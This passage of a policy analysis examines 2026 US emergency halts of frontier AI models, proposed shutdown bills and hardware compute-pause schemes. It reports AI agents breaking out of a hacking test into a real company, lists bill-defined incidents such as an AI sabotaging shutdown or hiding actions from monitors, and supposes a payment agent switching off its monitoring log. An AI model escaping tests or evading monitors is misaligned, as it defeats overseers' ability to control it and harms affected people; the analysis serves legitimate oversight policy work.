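In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If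 so, it is hard to see which evaluation justified the order. CAISI may have reached that view only after 12 June, or other officials may have judged the same results differently.

### Was access to the model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. BIS does this through "is informed" letters, which take effect without public rulemaking. The department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according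 to Just Security.

A chip sold abroad leaves the country, but the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

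The government could reply that access lets foreigners copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a vast number of questions. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The law best fits the case of foreign employees who can handle the weights, which is also the case that matters least to the public.

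The order was also much broader than its stated reason. The regulation concerns military intelligence services in specified countries, but the order covered people of every foreign nationality. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and argued that none was required.

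Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the authority plausible, while the later analysis in the Harvard Law Review found it novel and uncertain. Legion's lawsuit could have settled the question, but the government withdrew the controls a week after the filing, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide. Officials can therefore get what they want from a doubtful power if they withdraw the controls before a court rules. The power can also influence companies that have not received an order. Kessler told the committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for sharing models. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited the first release of its next model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

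### What the halt cost users

Legion, a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers, claimed that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, TechSpot reported. Legion was a litigant, and the model had been on the market for three days. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* reports that British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Some businesses may have lost service without choosing the model, because their software automatically switched to the newest version. Many had no clear remedy because, as Spencer Fane explains, the suspension was longer than the outages for which suppliers usually give credits but shorter than those that let a customer end a contract.

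These accounts include no estimate of the total loss. It was probably small compared with the loss from halting an established model, because customers had little time to build their work around Fable 5 and could switch to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. In the earlier option-value example, a rollback became worthless once stopping a bad system did as much harm as leaving it running. The Fable case shows that a halt can be tolerable on a model's fourth day, but not that it would still be tolerable once customers depend on the model.

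A halt can also make later halts less effective. Maldonado argues that foreign customers learnt that the US government can cut them off without warning, and that this helps Chinese developers of open-weight models, which no US authority can recall. If enough customers switch to those models, the next order will affect fewer of the systems people depend on.

### Aircraft and oil rigs

Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights crashed. China acted on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March, all before anyone had made a finding on the cause. As Perez recounts, the FAA let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing".

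The FAA's order had no end date and lasted until November 2020, when the agency listed the corrections that each aircraft needed "before further flight". Boeing had to change the flight-control software, pilots needed new training, and regulators had to recertify the aircraft. The FAA handled the Boeing 787 similarly in 2013, after two battery incidents. In both cases airlines could fly the aircraft again once they had made the required changes, even if investigators had not finished.

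The US Department of the Interior had less success in 2010, as Perez also describes. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, it ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the suspension as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge treated this as contempt, but an appeals court disagreed because the injunction covered only the first order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though the spill may have contributed to those losses.

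| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Boeing 737 MAX | Deepwater drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Disputed | Established | Left intact by the court |
| Public evidence at the time | Almost none from the government | Two crashes | One blowout |
| Scope | Two versions of one model | One type of aircraft | Deepwater rigs generally |
| Basis for return | Promises and a new classifier | Listed corrections | Six-month time limit |

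Copies of a hosted model share the same weights, much as every 737 MAX shared a design, so a serious fault in one deployment is usually evidence about all of them. That supports halting a whole model. An order against every frontier model because one had failed would resemble the drilling moratorium, which covered rigs that differed from one another. The Fable order can be criticised as too narrow because, if Anthropic's tests were right, the government restricted one model and left others with the same ability alone.

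### What 1,213 incidents add

Perez took his incidents from a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, which predates the Fable suspension and the July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. He excluded 187 of 1,400 entries because AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213, the 80% mentioned earlier. He counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so he did not count it as a stop when a shopping mall docked its security robots days after one hit a child.

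In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either legal authority or technical means was missing, and Perez recorded which.

| What was missing | Non-agentic systems | Systems assisting a human decision | Agentic systems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | 467 | 34 | 5 | 506 |
| Technical means | 71 | 25 | 30 | 126 |
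| Legal share | 87% | 58% | 14% | 80% |

New legal powers would therefore have addressed at most 52% of the 972 unstopped incidents. Another 35% needed someone to use existing means, and 13% needed new technology.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents separately. They agreed 80% of the time on what had stopped a system, but only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Adjusted for chance, the second figure is 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Perez settled disagreements by written rules and decided the agentic and physical cases himself. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. He has no agreement figure for the division between legal and technical gaps.

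The database contains only reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or later. It will rarely include cases where an engineer quietly stopped a system before it did harm, so the 80% is not an estimate of how often dangerous AI systems go unstopped in general.

The number of legal gaps depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classified harms from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps because he thought the main things missing were a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that reliable screening in advance is not technically feasible, so another researcher might call many of these gaps technical. If 190 of the 506 legal gaps were reclassified as technical, the two totals would be equal. The informational category alone, which includes many such harms, contributes 236.

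The deepfake rule has little bearing on the reversal for agentic systems, but that reversal is based on only 35 cases. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents, so the figures are better evidence about vehicles and robots than about agents that write code or make payments. Perez also had not registered this comparison in advance, and the models were less reliable at classifying autonomy than at identifying what stopped a system.

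### Evidence for the first order

A halting law should let officials act on preliminary evidence, as the FAA did. In the earlier example, a bad system does three times as much harm as a good one does good, so stopping is the better choice once the chance that the system is bad exceeds 25%. If the harm were thirty times the benefit, the threshold would fall to about 3%. If the law required officials to show that a system was more likely than not to be dangerous, they would often stop the worst systems too late.

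A low threshold also means many mistaken halts. At exactly 25%, three out of four halted systems would be good. The first order should therefore expire soon, and officials should need stronger evidence to extend it. They should also have to tell the developer in writing what danger they suspect, what tests were done and who ran them, with a confidential annex if necessary. The House members asked Lutnick for much of this information six days after the order.

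Maldonado proposes that officials first disclose the problem confidentially and give the developer a fixed time to repair it, unless there is a credible risk of catastrophe. A dated written request would also have settled whether Anthropic refused to act, as Sacks claimed. Maldonado would also require proof that the capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. This condition goes too far, because a developer could then defend a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous rival. The law could instead require officials to explain why they are treating similar models differently.

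Officials should also ask whether the company can carry out an order as written, since Anthropic could not. The order should say what happens to tasks already in progress, as the FAA did when it let aircraft land. Stopping a machine can create a hazard. At Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013, firefighters shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train, and the train's air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and 47 people died. Perez notes that regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it stops.

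### Review that arrives in time

Legion sued 11 days into a halt that lasted 19, so an ordinary court timetable would have been too slow. Anthropic objected in public but resolved the dispute through negotiation. Developers that depend on officials' goodwill may often prefer to do the same, so review should happen whether or not a developer is willing to sue. A law could send every halt order to a judge or independent panel within, say, ten days, and let affected customers submit evidence. The order would stay in force during the review unless the reviewer found that it had no reasonable basis.

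The drilling case shows why the law should also cover replacement orders. An agency that loses in court because it gave poor reasons should be able to issue a new order with better ones, since the danger may be real. But it should have to identify the new evidence or narrower scope that answers the court's objection. Otherwise it could keep an activity halted by issuing one defective order after another.

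### Proof before a restart

The FAA's directive is a better model for restart conditions than Lutnick's letters. Airlines knew what they had to change and which agency would decide whether they had done enough. Lutnick withdrew the AI controls in return for commitments whose detailed terms remain undisclosed, and he reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

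An AI regulator should have to state within days which risk the developer must reduce, how testers will measure it and who will run the tests. When the developer submits results, the regulator should have a deadline to accept them or explain what is missing. If the regulator missed the deadline, the system would stay off, but the developer could ask the reviewer to decide.

The tests should go beyond the fault that prompted the halt. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% applies to one technique. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring might catch that person sooner, and Anthropic maintains that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Independent testers should still try variations on the technique and repeated attempts. They should also measure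 how many harmless requests the new safeguard blocks, because it will keep affecting users after the halt ends.

Regulators can restore access in stages, starting with users they can identify and monitor. They should publish the criteria for choosing those users, because early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage. In June, Lutnick chose the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

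## What would the proposed emergency shutdown laws add?

On 23 July 2026, about six weeks after Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would each give officials an explicit power to halt a frontier model. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security and require companies to keep the technical means to obey its orders. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would give it to the Commerce Department and set rules for ending an order. Neither bill had left committee by the start of December.

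### The Hugging Face break-in and the timing of the bills

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later and, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, cited both the break-in and the government's action against Anthropic in June. But the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft its sponsors released in June. The break-in probably affected the bills' timing and publicity more than their contents.

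The July break-in also exposed a gap in Lieu's bill. Homeland Security could act only after a "covered incident", which must happen outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The exclusion has a good purpose, since companies would have a reason to test less if a bad test could lead to a shutdown. But in July the agents left the test and attacked a real company. Homeland Security could argue that the attack took place outside the test, but a court might disagree. The drafters could settle the point by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

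It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast describes it as limited to systems that a company offers to others. But the definitions can be read more broadly, because a company qualifies based on its outside customers and revenue, while a technology qualifies based only on its training cost. OpenAI would qualify through its released models, so an order might also apply to an unreleased one. A laboratory with no customers would be exempt, however capable its models were.

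### What companies would have to be able to do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. It would apply only to companies that offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. A developer that only published its weights for download, without hosting the model, would probably fall outside the bill.

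Homeland Security would also have 90 days to issue a rule requiring companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The list does not include stopping a training run.

When it writes the rule, the department must consider requiring a graduated set of measures. A company might first slow the system down or disable one capability, then suspend the system, and finally shut it down. The measures also include moving an operation that depends on the system to a backup or to an earlier version. This is the only mention of rollback in either bill. The department may leave this measure out of the rule, and the bill does not include it in its list of actions for emergency orders. That list is not exhaustive, so an order to return to an earlier version might still be lawful. But companies might have no earlier version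 to return to unless the rule had already made them keep one ready.

California legislators tried to impose a similar duty in 2024 with SB 1047. Before training a model that met the bill's thresholds for computing power and cost, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant stopping the training and operation of the model and of any derivative the developer controlled. The duty did not cover copies on other people's machines, which a developer that had published its weights could not shut down. The bill would also have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and to describe in advance the conditions under which they would carry one out. It left the decision to the developer and did not create an official who could order an emergency shutdown.

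Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to Lieu's $100 million threshold. Homeland Security could lower that threshold in its yearly update, which partly answers the objection, but the bill also requires the department to weigh the burden on small businesses.

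SB 1047 would have extended the duty to operators of large computing clusters, who would have needed the ability to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. A proposed UK amendment also concerns powers over both data centres and AI models. Such powers would help a government deal with a developer that refused an order or was based abroad. They are also less precise, because shutting down a data centre may cut off many customers who have nothing to do with the dangerous model.

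### When Homeland Security could act

The AI Kill Switch Act lists four kinds of covered incident:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
- it conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

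In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that is justified. The first part of this criticism is the weakest for this bill, because the bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and then acts through the director of CISA, the agency that ran the lapsed chemical security programme. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), Lieu argues for the bill by saying that the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

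Frazier and Klaassen have a stronger point about when a shutdown is justified. Only one of the bill's four kinds of incident requires any harm. Read literally, the definition of a loss-of-control scenario could include a scheduling assistant that ignored an instruction and booked the wrong flight. The bill requires any order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a trivial fault could not justify a full shutdown. But officials could still open the process over almost any frontier system, since all of them sometimes do things nobody intended.

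In another respect, the power is too narrow. The bill requires the Secretary to determine that a covered incident "has occurred", although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". If evaluators showed that a model on sale could help someone build a biological weapon, Homeland Security could not use the power unless the model had also hidden something or pursued a goal of its own. The June order against Anthropic would also have failed this test, because nobody had reported an incident of any of the four kinds.

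### Obeying, appealing and refusing

After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data the system records about its own operation) as soon as practicable. It must also tell operators and users how the order may affect them and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Homeland Security must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic method. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers include neither this duty to verify nor the duty to preserve weights. But the preservation duty starts only with the order and covers only the halted technology, so the company could already have deleted the earlier version needed for a rollback.

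The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The petition does not suspend the order, and it fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill sets no timetable for the court.

The order has no expiry date, so the system would stay off if the department took no further action. The bill also doesn't specify what the company must show before it can restart the system. The Secretary could presumably lift an order, but would not have to set a test for restarting, respond to new evidence or review the order at intervals. Perez found that existing law also neglects restart conditions, but the power in this bill is much stronger.

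Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company that just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the higher penalty would be nearly 15 times that. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, the same penalty would be about 15% of revenue, and the company might choose to pay it for a week while it contested the order. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an injunction.

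One clause could weaken the duty to maintain an off-switch. Under it, a failure to comply is not a violation if a "technical defect" caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a company's shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency, the company could argue that the failure was a technical defect and escape any penalty by repairing it four weeks later. Drafters could prevent this by limiting the clause to late paperwork and faults found in drills.

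### The FRONTIER Act's two-stage orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Perez's survey of proposals omits, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, including training runs and unreleased models. Emergency orders could apply to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These orders have no revenue threshold, so they could cover a laboratory with no customers.

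Commerce could act before an incident occurs, but only if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means the model creates a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of the developer or a user.

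The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons, and would last 90 days. The Secretary could extend it for up to 90 days at a time, making a new finding for each extension. The bill sets no end date for the Secretary's power to issue orders.

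Every order under the FRONTIER Act must state the criteria for lifting it and, if the developer could remove the danger, describe how. The developer can apply for release at any time, and the Secretary must reply within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the criteria or the risk has passed. Both bills leave the restart decision with the official who ordered the halt, but only the FRONTIER Act specifies what that official must decide and sets a deadline.

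A shutdown order would apply automatically to versions of the model made by adjusting, compressing or merging its weights, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of the order and acted together with them, which could include a cloud company that kept the model running. It would not bind someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded the weights.

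Each violation would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A person who wilfully broke an order could also face a $1 million fine and ten years in prison. The threat of prison may deter a very large company more effectively than fines, because its executives cannot treat a prison sentence as a business expense.

### What Anthropic would have received in June

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June 2026, Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic a preliminary basis for the order, describe the danger "with reasonable particularity" and say what would end the halt. He would also have had to send Congress a copy within three days.

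Anthropic's main defence, that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, might not have helped it. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", so information available from a rival's model would not be excluded. Anthropic could still have argued that the definition covers only help that is "not publicly available", which would rule out help available from several public models. The two phrases support opposite conclusions, and the sponsors should choose between them.

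The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds, so the whole June halt could have passed without ordinary judicial review. The bill provides an administrative hearing instead, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office stresses that the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order there. But the Secretary chooses the hearing officer and need only show "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. The AI Kill Switch Act gives developers a less generous hearing but lets them go to court at once.

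The quality of the evidence would also depend on preparation. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. If no methods have been published, the Secretary could skip the assessment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises a related doubt about the new Under Secretary for AI Security, whose office would have to process incident reports, license auditors, review thresholds and collect fees as well as advise on emergency orders. If the office were short of technical staff, it could contribute little in a crisis. Outside auditors could partly make up for this, because the largest developers would have to retain one, and an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

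### The only federal route

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to the Act's section on emergency orders. A developer could sue to block any order that broke this rule.

The exclusivity clause would protect developers from another improvised halt under a law written for something else. It would also remove the kind of statutory fallback that kept export controls and surveillance going when their main statutes lapsed. If a court struck down the emergency section but left the clause in force, officials might have no lawful way to stop a model they thought was about to cause a catastrophe.

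The clause applies only when the government acts because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could also avoid it by giving a different reason. A future Secretary could cite the risk from foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, or describe the danger as less urgent. The government could then use a vaguer power with no expiry date or restart criteria.

The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as they stand. The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention the FRONTIER Act, so Homeland Security could probably still act on smaller incidents but would lose its authority over the most serious ones. A one-sentence cross-reference would fix this.

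### One incident under both bills

Suppose a company sells an agent that pays suppliers for 400 hospitals. The model behind it meets the size thresholds in both bills, and the company earned $2 billion from it last year. At one hospital, in ordinary use, the agent switches off the log that a monitoring program reads and sends $3 million to the wrong accounts. The company discovers this on day 0. Assume it reports at the last permitted moment and each department issues an order the next day.

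| Day | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | | Report due at Commerce |
| 4 | | Provisional order, if the risk is catastrophic |
| 14 | | Last day to request a hearing |
| 15 | Report due at Homeland Security | |
| 16 | Emergency order | |
| 18 | Last day to petition the Secretary | |
| 23 | Answer due, and silence means refusal | |
| 44 | | Hearing decision due |
| 49 | | Provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
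| 76 | Last day to go to court | |

Commerce would hear of the incident 12 days before Homeland Security but might be unable to act. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes this mismatch in the FRONTIER Act. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, but Commerce can issue an order only if there is a danger on a very large scale. The $3 million loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. If the same fault could strike all 400 hospitals at once, the loss would be $1.2 billion, and Commerce could argue that this was a foreseeable single incident in which the agent had evaded its user's control. With 300 hospitals, the loss would be $900 million, and Commerce would have to show a danger to patients instead.

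Homeland Security would have no such difficulty, because hiding an action from a monitor is a covered incident whatever the loss. It could order the company to suspend the agent's access to payments and leave the rest of the service running. It could perhaps also order a return to last year's version, if the company had kept a working copy. The company would have to preserve the weights and telemetry, so investigators could try to find out why the agent had switched off the log. The main weakness is that the agent could go on making payments for 15 days before the company had to report, unless the company suspended it voluntarily or Homeland Security learnt of the problem from someone else.

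Now suppose the company repairs the fault by day 30. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the deadline to petition passed on day 18, and nothing requires the Secretary to consider the repair. The company could still go to court until day 76, but judges would probably ask whether the order was justified when the Secretary issued it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer by day 44.

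Suppose instead that the company has repaired nothing. Homeland Security's order continues. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a final order only after the hearing is over and while the provisional order is still in force. If the company asks for a hearing on the last day and the decision takes the full 30 days, the Secretary has five days, from day 44 to day 49, to complete the written finding. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the agent may resume. The bill then forbids a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different, and without one there can be no final order. The exclusivity clause would rule out using other federal powers on the same ground. A department that missed the deadline by a few days could therefore lose its authority over a known danger.

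A short first order is sensible when the evidence is thin, but the sponsors could still allow it to be extended or replaced. For example, they could let a provisional order continue for two more weeks if the hearing had upheld it, or let the Secretary issue a new one if the developer had not met the stated criteria. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, needs a date by which the Secretary must justify the order again.

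### Whether either could pass

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the current session ends in early January, after which any unfinished bill would have to start again. By early October, the bill's co-sponsors included a second Republican, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9917* (2026). In November, House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, so he will have some control over the agenda in the new Congress.

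Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome delaying tactics in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the AI industry. If he vetoed a shutdown law and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 259 and 56 Democratic votes, supporters would still need 31 other House members and 11 other senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support for kill-switch laws in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

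The FRONTIER Act may change before anyone votes on it. As introduced, it would displace new state transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on frontier developers. Lieu has said he would reject a federal law that stopped states from going further. In an outline published on 19 November, Trahan proposed to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by 1 December, Lau and colleagues report, and she may go ahead without him.

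## Can a pause in training be enforced through chips, data centres and treaties?

Taking a model away from the public does not stop its developer from training the next one. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did not forbid training, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not list stopping a training run among the abilities companies must have. Developers train models on their own or rented servers, so people outside the company may not know about it.

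Proposals for a pause in training focus on hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Large training runs need data centres full of specialised chips that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and the number of calculations used in training is a rough measure of what a model can do. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

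### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for such a pause. Its "Compute Pause Button" would track chipmaking equipment, finished chips and the customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Governments would cap chip production and license exports. The chips would count their calculations and stop at a limit.

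The plan doesn't set its own threshold but cites two figures common in other proposals: 10²⁵ calculations for a training run, and a capacity of 10²⁰ calculations a second for a cluster of connected chips. An expert panel would revise the threshold, lowering it when a new model matched an older one's test results with less computing.

A cluster running at 10²⁰ calculations a second would complete 10²⁵ in about 28 hours. Even at a third of that speed, it would take three and a half days. Monthly inspections would come too late to stop the run, so the control has to work automatically or apply before the run begins.

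Several bodies would share enforcement. An international agency, modelled on those that inspect nuclear and chemical plants, would keep the chip registry and audit it. National authorities would license exports and punish violations, while cloud companies would turn away customers they had not verified. Whoever issues the licences that keep chips running would control the pause, but Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open whether that would be a national regulator or a treaty body.

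### Chips that stop unless someone renews them

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how such a licence could work. The manufacturer would build thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs to work, and keeps an allowance of calculations that starts at zero when the chip is switched on.

To get an allowance, the block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance, which falls by one with each calculation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the operation it controls. An old licence can't be reused because it matches only the number the authoriser signed.

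The chip stops by default when it receives no signal, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and offline. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

In this basic design, the allowance covers every kind of calculation, so refusing to renew it would stop a chip from running existing models as well as from training new ones. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only approved models or tasks. Until then, officials who wanted to pause only training would need to know which chips a developer was using for it.

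The size of each licence also affects how much training can continue after officials decide on a halt. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop the chips. But if officials issued a week's allowance just before deciding on a halt, the cluster described above, running at a third of its full speed, could still complete two runs of 10²⁵ calculations. Smaller allowances would make the pause take effect sooner but accidental stoppages more likely. A government shutdown as long as the six-week one in autumn 2025 would stop every licensed chip unless the law kept the licensing office open.

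### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari rates 20 hardware controls by how close they are to use. The ratings are his own, based on published work, and he warns that secret or proprietary projects may be further ahead.

| Stage | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Cloud billing records, suspension of cloud accounts, chip export controls | Cloud controls miss privately owned chips, and export controls work mainly at the point of sale |
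| In use for other purposes | Security features on the H100, Intel's paid unlocking of processor features | Not built to resist an owner who attacks the chip |
| Tested or feasible soon | Software that recognises training, location checks based on signal delay | Unproven against determined evasion |
| Only designed | Petrie's security blocks, sealed supervisor processors | Nobody had made or attacked one by April 2026 |

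The software in the third row used signs such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

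The supervisor processor in the last row would sit in a tamper-proof box with the AI chip and monitor everything that went in or out. It could enforce more detailed rules than an off-switch, but a single flaw in it could defeat the whole control.

Al Ramiah and colleagues claim that "credible mechanisms already exist", which is true of customer checks and export controls but not of a secure off-switch. They identify a quicker option: adding licensing to existing chips through a firmware update (a change to the software built into the hardware). They expect this to take less than a year to develop, but rate its resistance to tampering as low.

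Ansari cites estimates that the secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in 2026, they would become common between about 2031 and 2034. He thinks governments could lose their leverage over chipmaking between 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to train without large clusters.

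### Building the means to halt before deciding to halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes an "Off Switch", the technology, law and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, from a "Halt", the decision to use it. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects human extinction if companies soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They favour a halt, but their main request is to "preserve the option", which people who disagree about the danger could also support.

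They leave many legal questions open, including whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow. The June order only partly resolves this, because officials relied on a disputed power and did not use it against training. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend training would work only inside the United States or against developers that American courts can reach.

The institute's later draft treaty is more specific. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. A treaty binds governments, so each member would also need domestic laws to bind companies and researchers. To carry out this one, those laws would have to:

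- ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴;
- make owners declare their AI chips, and ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites;
- give inspectors access to data centres and protect whistleblowers;
- control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment;
- restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or help people evade the monitoring.

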